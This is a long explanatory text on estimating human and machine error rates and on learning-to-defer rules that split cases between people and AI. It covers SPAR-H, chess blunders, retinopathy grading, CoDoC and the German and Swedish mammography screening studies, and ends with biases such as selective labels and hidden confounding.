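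Now suppose the instruments are also misleading, which has a factor of 50. The product becomes 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is impossible for a probability. When three or more conditions are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula, in which N is the nominal probability and M is the product of the factors:

error probability = N × M ÷ (N × (M − 1) + 1)

With N = 0.01 and M = 200, the result is 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67. The formula multiplies the odds of an error instead of the probability, so the result cannot exceed 1.

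An analyst can apply SPAR-H to a control room that nobody has built yet, but the result depends heavily on judgement. If one analyst rates a display "poor" (a factor of 10) and another rates it "misleading" (50), their estimates will differ fivefold on that factor alone. The factors also overlap. A shortage of time causes stress, so an analyst who counts both may count part of the same problem twice.

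*The International HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Dang and colleagues, 2014) reports the lessons of a large international study that compared the predictions of SPAR-H and other methods with what crews did. Licensed operators worked through accident scenarios in a research simulator in Halden, Norway. Teams of analysts from several countries predicted where the operators would have trouble, without knowing the results.

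In one accident scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate the damaged generator within a set time. One of 14 crews failed in the standard version. Seven of the 14 failed in a harder version, where a broken steam line hid the radiation readings that usually reveal the leak.

Teams of analysts often gave widely different estimates for the same task, even when they used the same method. Some estimates were also too optimistic about the hardest tasks. According to the study, much of the trouble arose before any multiplication, when analysts work out what the crew will see and how the procedures will guide them. An analyst who doesn't realise that the radiation readings will be missing has no reason to choose a high factor for the equipment.

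Fourteen crews are enough to reveal a serious underestimate, such as a predicted failure rate of 1% for a task that half the crews fail, but too few to confirm that a failure rate is low. Even if none of the 14 fails, the true rate could be as high as 19%, so no one could tell from the simulator results whether a prediction of 1 in 1,000 was more accurate than one of 1 in 10.

### Errors in 24.6 million chess moves

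Chess provides an enormous number of human decisions that can be checked for errors with certainty. Computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces, so the best possible result of each move is known. Anderson and colleagues collected 24.6 million decisions in such positions by amateurs on an internet chess server, and another 880,000 from tournaments between leading players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

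They compared three kinds of information. They measured skill by the player's rating, time by how much the player had left in a game that allowed each side three minutes, and difficulty mainly by the share of legal moves that were blunders, which they call the "blunder potential". If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 are blunders, the blunder potential is 0.5, and someone moving at random would blunder half the time.

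Real players do much better than that, and a simple formula roughly describes how much better. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given good move as any given blunder, and β is the blunder potential, then

blunder rate = β ÷ (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. The formula gives the following rates.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs | Tournament players |
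|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 38% | 8% |

Difficulty mattered so much that a tournament player rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in positions with a blunder potential of 0.9 than a weak amateur rated 1200 did in positions with a blunder potential of 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues then tried to predict individual blunders. They used 600,000 moves, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

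| Information used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Skill of both players | 55% |
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
| Difficulty, skill and time | 75% |

Once the model included the difficulty of the position, adding information about the player and the clock did not measurably improve its predictions. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions and guessed in which one the player had blundered. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 79% for the model.

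Skill still matters, even if it is a poor predictor of individual mistakes. Suppose a strong player blunders on 3% of moves and a weak one on 5%. Knowing who is playing barely helps to predict any single move, but over 1,000 moves the weak player makes about 20 more blunders. An organisation should therefore consider skill when choosing whom to hire.

Skill also becomes more informative when the case stays the same. When different players were compared within each of 25 very common positions, skill alone gave 62% correct predictions, time alone 54%, and both together 63%. In a few common positions, however, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. An organisation that assumed its most experienced people were best at every kind of case would misjudge those cases.

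The 75% has the same problem as the BMW figure, because half of the moves in the test were blunders, compared with about 4.5% in the full data they came from. If the model is equally accurate on good and bad moves, only about one in eight of the moves it flags in the full data would be a blunder.

The larger obstacle to using this method outside chess is that blunder potential is calculated from a complete list of right and wrong moves. Someone with such a list for medical diagnosis would not need to predict the doctor's errors. Without such a list, analysts in other fields have to estimate difficulty from the case itself.

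### Where doctors will disagree about an eye image

Raghu and colleagues tried to predict machine and human errors in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the back of the eye and can cause blindness. Doctors grade a photograph of the eye from 1 to 5, and a patient with a grade of 3 or more needs to see a specialist. For more than a fifth of the photographs, some doctors gave a grade below 3 while others gave 3 or more.

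The 2018 study trained a network to predict directly from a photograph whether doctors would disagree about it. The more obvious approach, predicting the grades first and then measuring their spread, can go wrong when doctors have information that the network lacks. Suppose that two equal-sized groups of patients have identical photographs, but their medical histories show that one group is ill and the other healthy. Doctors who see the histories never disagree. A network given only the photographs would predict a 50% chance of illness for every patient, which looks like maximum disagreement, whereas a network trained on disagreement itself would learn that there is none.

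The direct method predicted disagreement slightly better than the best version of the two-step method, with an AUC of 78.1% against 76.6%.

To study errors as well as disagreement, Raghu and colleagues also used a smaller set of photographs for which specialists had discussed each case and agreed on a grade. The best network predicted, with an AUC of 81%, where the majority of individual grades would differ from the agreed one. It ranked photographs by difficulty about as well as grades from five doctors per photograph would.

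Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, also predicted the machine's errors. In addition to their existing network for diagnosing the disease, they trained one network to predict where doctors would err and another to predict where the diagnostic network would. The machine was better on average, but doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs. Comparing the two predicted risks for each photograph can help decide whether a doctor or the machine should read it.

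Neural networks are often poorly calibrated, so before comparing actual error rates, they put the machine on the same scale as the doctors. They kept only the order in which the diagnostic network ranked the photographs. In effect, they picked one doctor's grade at random for each photograph, counted how many of those grades called for a specialist, and referred the same number of photographs from the top of the network's ranking. A photograph's probability of referral was how often it would be referred if they repeated this many times. This matches the machine to the doctors' overall referral rate, which may be too high or too low.

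A simpler way to find the machine's likely errors is to use its own uncertainty, which is greatest when its output is close to 50%. Ranking photographs by uncertainty identified 35% of the test set on which the machine made no errors. The two error-predicting networks together increased this to 44%, so the machine's uncertainty contained much, but not all, of the useful information.

Both error-predicting networks were trained on disagreement, because most of the photographs had no agreed grade. If all the doctors make the same mistake on a photograph, it counts as easy in the training data, so the predictions are probably weakest for errors that doctors share. A second opinion would not catch those errors either.

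### How much data, and about whom

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | A detailed description of the task, and no recorded failures | How a typical trained operator or crew will do under stated conditions |
| BMW's disengagement models | Thousands of recorded failures of the same driving system | Whether that system will disengage in the next few seconds |
| Chess model | Hundreds of thousands of decisions with known right answers | How risky a type of position is for players of a given skill |
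| Eye-image networks | A large collection of photographs, many graded by more than one doctor | How likely a typical doctor, or the machine, is to err on a given photograph |

None of these methods uses a person's own record to predict how that person will do. The chess model uses a player's rating but treats everyone with the same rating alike, and the eye-image networks do not use the doctors' identities. Machines are easier to predict from past records because every copy of the same software should behave the same way, so failures from a whole fleet can be combined into one record.

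One person's record of decisions grows slowly. An analyst needs about 450 of that person's decisions with verified outcomes to estimate a 5% error rate to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. Estimating the rate separately for ten types of case takes about 4,500 decisions, and the person's error rates may have changed by the time that many are recorded.

A common compromise is to start from the group's error rate and move towards the individual's as evidence accumulates:

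estimated error rate = (person's errors + k × group's error rate) ÷ (person's cases + k)

The number k sets how many cases the group's record counts as, and it should be larger when the group's members differ little from one another. Suppose the group's rate is 5%, k is 100, and a new radiologist has made 6 errors in 50 cases. The radiologist's own rate is 12%, but the estimate is (6 + 5) ÷ 150, or about 7%. After 500 cases with the same 12% rate, the estimate would be about 11%. The formula reduces the effect of bad luck on a newcomer's estimate, but it also takes longer to identify someone who really is worse or better than the group.

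## Choosing who handles each case

An organisation that can estimate how likely the person and the machine are to be right about a case can use those estimates to choose between them. The rule is to give case x to the person if

P(person right on x) − P(machine right on x) > c

where c is the cost of the person's time as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth. If a wrong decision costs £100 and the person's time costs £5 a case, c is 0.05, so the person has to be more than 5 percentage points likelier to be right. When time costs nothing, the rule picks whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that no other rule based on the same information makes fewer errors on average.

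The rule treats all errors as equally serious. If missing a cancer is worse than raising a false alarm, the organisation should compare expected harm instead of probabilities. If it has a fixed number of staff, it can rank the cases by the gap between the two probabilities and give staff the top cases until their time runs out.

### Why the machine's confidence is not enough

A simpler rule is to pass a case to a person whenever the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. Researchers have studied this approach since 1970, usually assuming that every deferral carries the same penalty. This amounts to assuming that the person is equally good at every case.

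Suppose a machine reads two X-rays, each with 70% confidence. One is blurred, and a radiologist would read it correctly 60% of the time. The other shows a rare condition that the radiologist knows well and would diagnose correctly 95% of the time. If every X-ray below a threshold of 80% confidence goes to the radiologist, both of these do, although the machine would do better on the blurred one. The same threshold leaves the machine with an X-ray that it reads with 85% confidence, even if the radiologist would be right 99% of the time.

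The person may also have information the machine lacks, such as the patient's history. A record of the person's past decisions might show where that information helps, which can't be determined from the machine's confidence.

### 800 ordinary cases and 200 unusual ones

Suppose 1,000 cases are of two types, ordinary and unusual, that anyone can tell apart beforehand. The machine is right on 95% of the ordinary cases and 60% of the unusual ones. The person is right on 85% of the ordinary cases and 80% of the unusual ones.

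| Who decides | Right on 800 ordinary cases | Right on 200 unusual cases | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Person alone | 680 | 160 | 840 |
| Machine takes ordinary cases, person takes unusual ones | 760 | 160 | 920 |

Dividing the cases by type produces synergy, even though neither the person nor the machine has improved. An organisation that compared only the overall accuracies, 88% and 84%, would have given every case to the machine. The person spends time on 200 cases to gain 40 more correct decisions, so the division is worthwhile if c is below 0.2.

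The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If a quarter of the unusual cases go to the machine by mistake, the team loses 10 correct decisions, and if a tenth of the ordinary cases go to the person, it loses another 8. The team then makes 902 correct decisions, still more than the machine alone.

The organisation also has to estimate the four accuracies from past cases, which is a more serious problem. Suppose it has only 10 unusual cases that both the person and the machine decided. If their errors are unrelated, the machine has about an 11% chance of scoring higher than the person on those 10, and there is a 12% chance of a tie. An organisation misled by such a small sample would leave the unusual cases with the machine and get 880 right instead of 920.

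The chance that the machine scores higher falls to about 6% with 20 past unusual cases and 1% with 50. But only a fifth of cases are unusual, so collecting 50 takes about 250 cases, each with a verified outcome and a decision from both the person and the machine.

Dividing cases into more types can reveal larger differences between the person and the machine, but leaves fewer past cases of each type. With 20 types, 10 past cases of each, and a true accuracy gap of 20 percentage points in every type, the less accurate of the two would have the better record in about two types.

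### Comparing two error models

Most real cases don't fall into clear types, so both probabilities have to be estimated with statistical models. The most direct method is to train the machine first, then fit a second model to the person's past decisions to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two probabilities for each new case. Raghu and colleagues did much the same with their two error-predicting networks for eye photographs. The method works with any machine, and it finds the best rule if there is enough data and the models are flexible enough.

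Mozannar and Sontag object that the machine learns its task without regard to which cases it will keep, so part of its training goes into cases the person will handle anyway. They illustrate this with two groups of cases and a simple machine that can only separate the answers with a straight line. The person is always right about the larger group. A line fitted to both groups may fit neither, while a line fitted only to the smaller group would work well, and the person could handle the rest.

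### Training the machine for the cases it keeps

The alternative is to train the machine and the deferral rule together. Training tries to minimise a quantity called the loss. For a human-machine team, the loss on one past case is

loss = (1 − r) × [machine wrong] + r × ([person wrong] + c)

where r is 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if the machine keeps it, and each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The first term charges for the machine's errors on the cases it keeps. The second charges for the person's errors on deferred cases, and for the person's time. The machine's errors on deferred cases cost nothing, so it can specialise in the others.

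This loss is hard to minimise directly because it jumps between values instead of changing smoothly as the machine learns. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth version in which "defer" is an extra answer. A machine that diagnoses patients as ill or healthy would then produce three probabilities, for "ill", "healthy" and "defer", which add up to 1. The loss, leaving out the cost of the person's time, is

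loss = −log p(correct answer) − [person right] × log p(defer)

The first term increases as the machine gives the correct answer a lower probability. The second increases as the machine gives "defer" a lower probability, but only if the person was right. After training, the machine defers whenever "defer" is at least as probable as any answer.

The earlier example shows why this works. On an unusual case, the person has an 80% chance of being right and the machine's best answer has a 60% chance. The loss is lowest when the machine gives "defer" a probability of 0.44 (0.8 ÷ 1.8) and its best answer 0.33 (0.6 ÷ 1.8), so it defers. On an ordinary case, the probabilities are 0.46 for "defer" and 0.51 for the best answer, so the machine handles it itself.

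Mozannar and Sontag also add a weight that reduces the first term on cases the person got right. At a weight of zero, the machine doesn't have to learn those cases. They tested this on 200 simulated problems similar to the straight-line example. With a weight of zero, the team's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points higher than with two separate error models (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 9.1). With the higher weights they tried, joint training only matched the separate models. The gain therefore depended on letting the machine ignore cases the person got right, and someone has to choose a weight that allows this.

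Most of their experts were simulated, but one experiment used labels that online workers had given to small photographs. A typical worker was right 95.2% of the time. With joint training, the team was right 96.3% of the time and passed 48% of the photographs to the person, compared with 95.1% and 21% with separate error models. The 1.2-point gain in accuracy is worth the extra use of the person only if c is below about 0.04.

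Overall accuracy can also rise while errors become more unevenly distributed. In a test on offensive tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless tweets were wrongly flagged. The rate was 23 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets when the machine worked alone, and 3 points higher for a simulated moderator who was equally accurate on both groups. When separate error models divided the tweets between the machine and the moderator, the gap rose to 45 points. An organisation should therefore check the combined results for each affected group, even if it has already checked the person and the machine separately.

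### Galaxies and lymph nodes

Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, tested joint training with decisions by real people. One of their methods uses the loss

loss = error of (q × person's answer + (1 − q) × machine's answer) + c × q

where q, between 0 and 1, indicates how strongly the rule favours asking the person. The first term charges for errors in the blended answer, and the second for the person's time. When q is close to 1, the machine's own answer hardly affects the loss, so training concentrates on cases where q is lower.

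Another method estimates how much the person's answer would improve the decision and requests that answer only if the expected improvement is worth more than c. Wilder and colleagues trained the models used for this estimate either separately or together.

The researchers used two collections of images. In the first, volunteers sorted galaxies into five classes, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers served as the correct answer. The researchers trained the models on 10,000 galaxies and tested them on 4,000. The second collection contained 127 slides of lymph node tissue, which pathologists had checked for breast cancer under time pressure. A pathologist with unlimited time provided the correct answer.

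The table shows how much training together reduced the total loss, which includes errors and the cost of asking people, for values of c from 0 to 0.2. The models with more layers and units are more capable.

| Task | Machine's models | Average reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxies | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
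| Lymph nodes | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| Lymph nodes | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% |

Training together helped most when the models were simple. A simple model can't learn everything, so it matters more which cases its training emphasizes than it would for a more capable model. But when Wilder and colleagues counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, the average reduction for the most capable lymph-node models rose from almost nothing to 1.7%.

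On the lymph-node slides, too, the jointly trained machine specialised in cases that the pathologists found hard. More than 68% of the pathologists' errors fell within a group containing only 10% of the slides. The separately trained machine was wrong on 29% of that group, and the jointly trained one on none of it. However, the jointly trained machine made more errors than the separately trained one on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. The hard group contained only about 13 of the 127 slides, so the improvement there amounts to roughly four slides. Some differences between the two kinds of training were not statistically significant for this task.

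A machine that has learned to leave certain cases to a pathologist will do worse on them than an ordinary machine would, which is a problem if the pathologist is unavailable. It has also adapted to the mistakes of the particular people in its training data, and may later work with different people.

### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't use joint training, because regulation or the manufacturer's rights prevent them from changing a diagnostic AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) introduces CoDoC, a system that leaves the diagnostic AI as it is. The researchers worked mainly at Google and DeepMind, and *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2023.

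For each past scan, CoDoC needs the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the verified outcome. From these it estimates how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. A setting determines how much weight to give missed disease compared with false alarms. CoDoC then finds the range of scores in which clinicians do better and defers new scans in that range to them.

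Few of the past scans show cancer, so the raw figures vary erratically from one score to the next. CoDoC smooths them. When there was little data, this made it more accurate than a simple search for the best cut-off scores. With plenty of data, the two methods gave nearly identical results.

The largest test used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 25,856 women screened in England between 2012 and 2015. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of them within 39 months. The researchers had built the deferral rule from 60,755 other examinations. A second test used 7,074 examinations from New York and an AI by different developers. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

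| Test | Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Two readers, with a third opinion if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| England | AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| England | CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| England | CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| New York | One reader | 96.7% | 84.5% |
| New York | AI alone | 86.7% | 70.0% |
| New York | CoDoC | 96.7% | 90.9% |

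In England, CoDoC would have reduced human readings per examination from 2.1 to 0.7. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

They also tested CoDoC on chest X-rays of 23,954 people at tuberculosis screening centres in Dhaka, Bangladesh, using half of them to build the rule. Five commercial AI systems had read the X-rays. CoDoC raised the specificity of three of the systems by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a meaningful loss of sensitivity, but didn't improve the two best.

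To find out why, the researchers built a rule from the test answers, which wouldn't be available in practice, and allowed it up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even this rule barely improved on the two best systems. An organisation can run the same check on its own records before paying for a deferral system. If a rule built from the answers doesn't help, an ordinary rule based on the same scores won't either.

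All these tests were retrospective, so no patient's care depended on CoDoC. The researchers took decisions that clinicians had already made and calculated what would have happened if CoDoC had chosen between those decisions and the AI's. The calculation assumes that radiologists would make the same decisions if they saw only the deferred scans, which would include far fewer easy ones. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as "hypothetical".

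The outcome data may also favour the readers. In New York, an examination counted as cancer only if a biopsy confirmed it within 120 days. Women seldom have a biopsy unless a reader has noticed something, so a cancer that the reader missed could easily have counted as a healthy case. This may explain part of the readers' 96.7% sensitivity. The problem is much smaller in England because follow-up there lasted 39 months.

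Theorists have since extended deferral to more complicated teams. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) and *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) deal with choosing between several experts, and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) deals with experts who vary. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers both which expert to choose and what advice to give them.

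No trial appears to have tested CoDoC on current patients. The closest work tested Google's mammography AI without CoDoC. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI found more cancers than the first reader in 115,973 past mammograms from England's health service. The researchers then ran it at 12 sites on 9,266 new cases, without letting it affect care. The new data differed enough from the old that they had to recalibrate the AI's threshold. CoDoC would have the same problem, because it uses the AI's score to choose between the AI and the clinician.

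### Mammography screening in Germany and Sweden

Two large studies have used AI to sort mammograms in routine screening. In Germany, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, which covered 461,818 women at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

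The AI gave each examination a score between 0 and 1 for how suspicious it looked. It tagged about 57% of examinations as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it activated a "safety net". If a radiologist using the software judged one of these examinations unsuspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. The other examinations had no tag or alert. Radiologists still read every examination, but they spent an average of 39 seconds on those tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

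The Swedish study, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations with a score of 10 went to two radiologists, and the rest to one. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on higher-risk examinations. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which are found after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due.

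| Study | Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRAIM | Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| PRAIM | Women recalled per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| MASAI | Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| MASAI | Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| MASAI | Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

In PRAIM, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), while the difference in recalls could have been due to chance. Radiologists changed their assessment after 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers in AI-group cases that the AI had tagged as normal.

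PRAIM was not randomised, and the radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some used the AI software to read the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this in their analysis, and the correction made a large difference. Before it, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4. Several further checks supported the corrected results, but the comparison still depends on a correction that a randomised trial would not have needed. The team also included employees of Vara, which makes the software.

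Random assignment makes MASAI's results easier to interpret. Earlier results from the trial showed 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers found, without more false positives, according to *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. But finding more cancers at screening isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better test of whether screening misses dangerous ones.

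The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI than without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial didn't establish a reduction. It narrowly met its goal of showing that AI would not increase the rate by more than 20%. This is still reassuring, since most of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two.

### Risk scores and readers' errors

Both studies sort examinations by the machine's risk score, and neither estimates how likely a radiologist is to misread a particular examination. CoDoC comes closer because it uses the clinicians' past accuracy at each score, but it treats two scans with the same score the same way, even if one is much harder for a person to read.

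| Approach | What the choice depends on | Estimate of the person's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training | The features of the case | For each case |
| CoDoC | The AI's score | An average for each score |
| PRAIM | The AI's score | None |
| MASAI | The AI's score | None |

A risk score is a sensible guide to where a second reader might help, since a second reader can only find cancers that are present. But the score doesn't account for whether the first reader would find the cancer alone. Suppose each mammogram in group A has a 30% chance of showing cancer, and a single reader misses 2% of those cancers. In group B the chance is only 3%, but the cancers are faint and a single reader misses 40% of them. Among 1,000 mammograms from each group, a single reader would miss 6 cancers in group A and 12 in group B. If a second reader could find all the missed cancers, group B would benefit twice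 as much. But MASAI's rule would favour group A, because its risk is ten times higher.

Nobody has yet shown in routine screening that assigning cases by readers' estimated errors finds more cancers than assigning them by risk alone. In both studies the AI also advised the radiologists, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the sorting. In MASAI, the AI's marks may have helped single readers find cancers they would otherwise have missed.

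Full deferral, in which the machine would clear some examinations by itself, also remains untested in routine care. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Compared with standard reading, the AI group would still have had 16.7% more cancers found and 15% fewer recalls, and the radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read. But the calculation could include only cancers found by then. Any that both the AI and the radiologists had missed would emerge during the two to three years of follow-up, and the team does not appear to have published those results yet.

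Researchers could first compare the two ways of sorting on past scans. Screening programmes such as Germany's already collect two independent readings of each examination, so they have plenty of data on what single readers miss. A randomised trial could then use the same AI and the same number of human readings in both groups, and vary only how examinations are chosen for a second reading. The trial would have to be very large. Even with 106,000 women, MASAI left the ratio of interval cancers uncertain by about a third in one direction and a fifth in the other, and the difference between two sorting rules is likely to be smaller than that.

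## When past records mislead

Anyone who builds a deferral rule from past cases assumes that the record is accurate and that future cases will resemble it. Hindsight can distort an accident report, reporting rules can skew an incident collection, and an operating record may contain too few failures to learn from. Even a hospital with thousands of automatically logged cases can be misled. It may not have checked every outcome or recorded what the doctor knew. The doctors, the machine or the patients may have changed since the cases were logged. The rule may also affect how well people do the work it sends them.

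### Outcomes nobody checked

Suppose a machine reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show disease. It flags 100 scans, including 40 of the 50, and doctors do further tests only on the flagged patients. The machine missed 10 cases, but the record contains only 40 confirmed cases and 60 false alarms, so the machine appears to have found every case.

Past records can mislead when an earlier decision determined which cases got a verified outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this the "selective labels" problem. In bail cases, for example, a court finds out whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so nobody knows whether the jailed defendants would have returned.

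The missing outcomes can also hide an improvement. Suppose a new machine flags 100 scans and finds 48 of the 50 diseased patients, including 8 that the old machine missed. If the hospital tests it on the old record and treats unchecked patients as healthy, those 8 are counted as false alarms. The new machine then scores 40 confirmed cases and 60 false alarms, the same as the old one. Leaving out the unchecked patients doesn't solve the problem, because the record would then contain nothing about the scans the old machine cleared.

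The most direct remedy is to check a random sample of the 900 cleared scans. But misses are rare, so the sample has to be large. If the hospital checks 90 scans, it will find one missed case on average, but it has a 35% chance of finding none. It would need to check about 230 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An audit finds more missed cases with the same number of checks if it checks a larger share of the high-risk scans. Suppose the 200 cleared scans with the highest risk scores contain 8 missed cases, and the other 700 contain 2. The hospital checks half of the first group and a tenth of the second, 170 scans in all, and finds 4.2 missed cases on average. A simple random sample of 170 would find 1.9 on average. To correct for the uneven sampling, the hospital counts each case found in the first group as 2 and each case in the second as 10, which gives the right total of 10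 on average.

The effort needed to check for missed cancers depends on the method. A second reading takes fairly little, but the second reader may miss the same faint cancers as the machine. A biopsy is more reliable, but few doctors would do one on a patient with no sign of disease. The hospital can also wait for missed cancers to appear, as in the English mammography data, which included 39 months of follow-up, but by then the machine may have changed.

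When audits are impossible, researchers can use differences between decision-makers to evaluate an algorithm. Lakkaraju and colleagues start with the most lenient judge, whose record includes outcomes for many defendants whom a stricter judge would have jailed. They let the algorithm choose which of those released defendants to jail until its release rate matches the stricter judge's, then compare how many defendants released by each fail to return to court. The comparison requires judges to receive similar cases, and it provides no evidence about defendants whom even the most lenient judge would jail.

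A deferral rule can create the same problem. Once it sends every case of some type to the machine, the record no longer shows how the person would do on those cases. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few bad early results can make a useful expert seem not worth consulting, after which the rule gets no evidence to correct that estimate. The paper's example is a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts become useful once the rule has learned to subtract the error, but the rule can learn this only if it keeps consulting the model. The paper's method therefore favours experts whose value is still uncertain. It also assumes that the true outcome becomes known after every decision, which is reasonable for weather but not for most scans.

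*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* covers the harder case where the rule gets feedback only on whether the option it chose was right. The algorithm makes a small share of its choices at random so that it also tries options it would otherwise not choose.

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example, with 800 ordinary and 200 unusual cases, assigns 5% of cases by coin toss. About 20 ordinary cases then go to the person, who is 10 percentage points less accurate on them than the machine, and 5 unusual cases go to the machine, which is 20 points less accurate on them than the person. The team makes about 3 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 cases. But the hospital sees the machine handle only about 5 unusual cases per 1,000, so it would need 10,000 cases to collect 50.

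### Information missing from the record

A doctor may notice that a patient is frail and choose a different treatment without writing down why. Suppose 200 patients have identical records, but the doctor can see that 100 are sturdy and 100 are frail. Their chances of recovery are as follows.

| Patients | With treatment | Without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sturdy | 80% | 50% |
| 100 frail | 40% | 60% |

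The doctor treats the sturdy patients and leaves the frail ones untreated, and 140 of the 200 recover. In the record, 80% of treated patients and 60% of untreated patients recovered. Treating everyone would have produced only 120 recoveries, but an analyst who knows nothing about frailty would expect 160 and conclude that the doctor should have done so. The analyst would be mistaking the doctor's good judgement for an error, and a deferral rule based on this analysis would take these patients away from the doctor.

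Statisticians call an unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome a hidden confounder. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a way to build a deferral rule when one is present. They calculate how good or bad each treatment's average result could be, given a limit on how strongly the hidden factor influenced the doctor's choices. This doesn't require working out what the doctor saw.

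The hidden factor may multiply or divide the odds of treatment predicted from the record by at most the limit, Λ. For example, if half of the patients with a certain record received treatment, Λ = 3 allows the true chance for any one of them to be between 25% and 75%. If Λ = 1, nothing hidden affected the choice.

The method produces a range of possible average outcomes for each of two treatments, and the more the ranges overlap, the stronger the case for deferring. In the paper's example, where higher scores are better, one treatment's range is 5 to 15 and the other's is 8 to 18. The ranges share 7 points of a total span of 13, so the target for "defer" is 7 ÷ 13, or 0.54. The targets for the two treatments are 0.39 and 0.61, based on the difference between the midpoints of their ranges. The final rule picks the option with the largest number, so a model that matched these targets exactly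 would choose the second treatment rather than defer, even though the ranges overlap across more than half of their total span.

An earlier method based its training target partly on each patient's outcome. In this example, its cost for deferring would be −12 if the patient scored 17 and −4 if the patient scored 9, although the difference might be due to chance alone. Li and colleagues use only the ranges, so their target is the same in both cases. They tested their rule on simulated and partly simulated data. On the simulated data, it made better decisions than the main alternatives at nearly every assumed level of hidden influence.

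The method depends on two assumptions that a hospital might not meet. The expert who receives the deferred cases must be the one who made the past decisions, and must go on deciding in the same way. Records that combine the decisions of many doctors, some of whom have left, don't meet these assumptions. Someone must also choose Λ, which cannot be estimated from the data. A value that is too low makes the rule overconfident, while one that is too high makes the ranges so wide that the rule defers more cases than necessary. In the example of the frail patients, the doctor's choice depended entirely on what was missing from the record, so no finite Λ would be large enough.

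A simpler remedy is to ask doctors to record why they departed from the usual treatment. This takes time in every such case and captures only the reasons they are aware of. For a common and important decision, a randomised trial of the treatment may be worth the expense, because random assignment ensures that the hidden factor doesn't influence who gets the treatment.

### Tired people and changing skills

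Even a complete record can mislead if it averages a person's performance at their best and at their worst. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The share of healthy women they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

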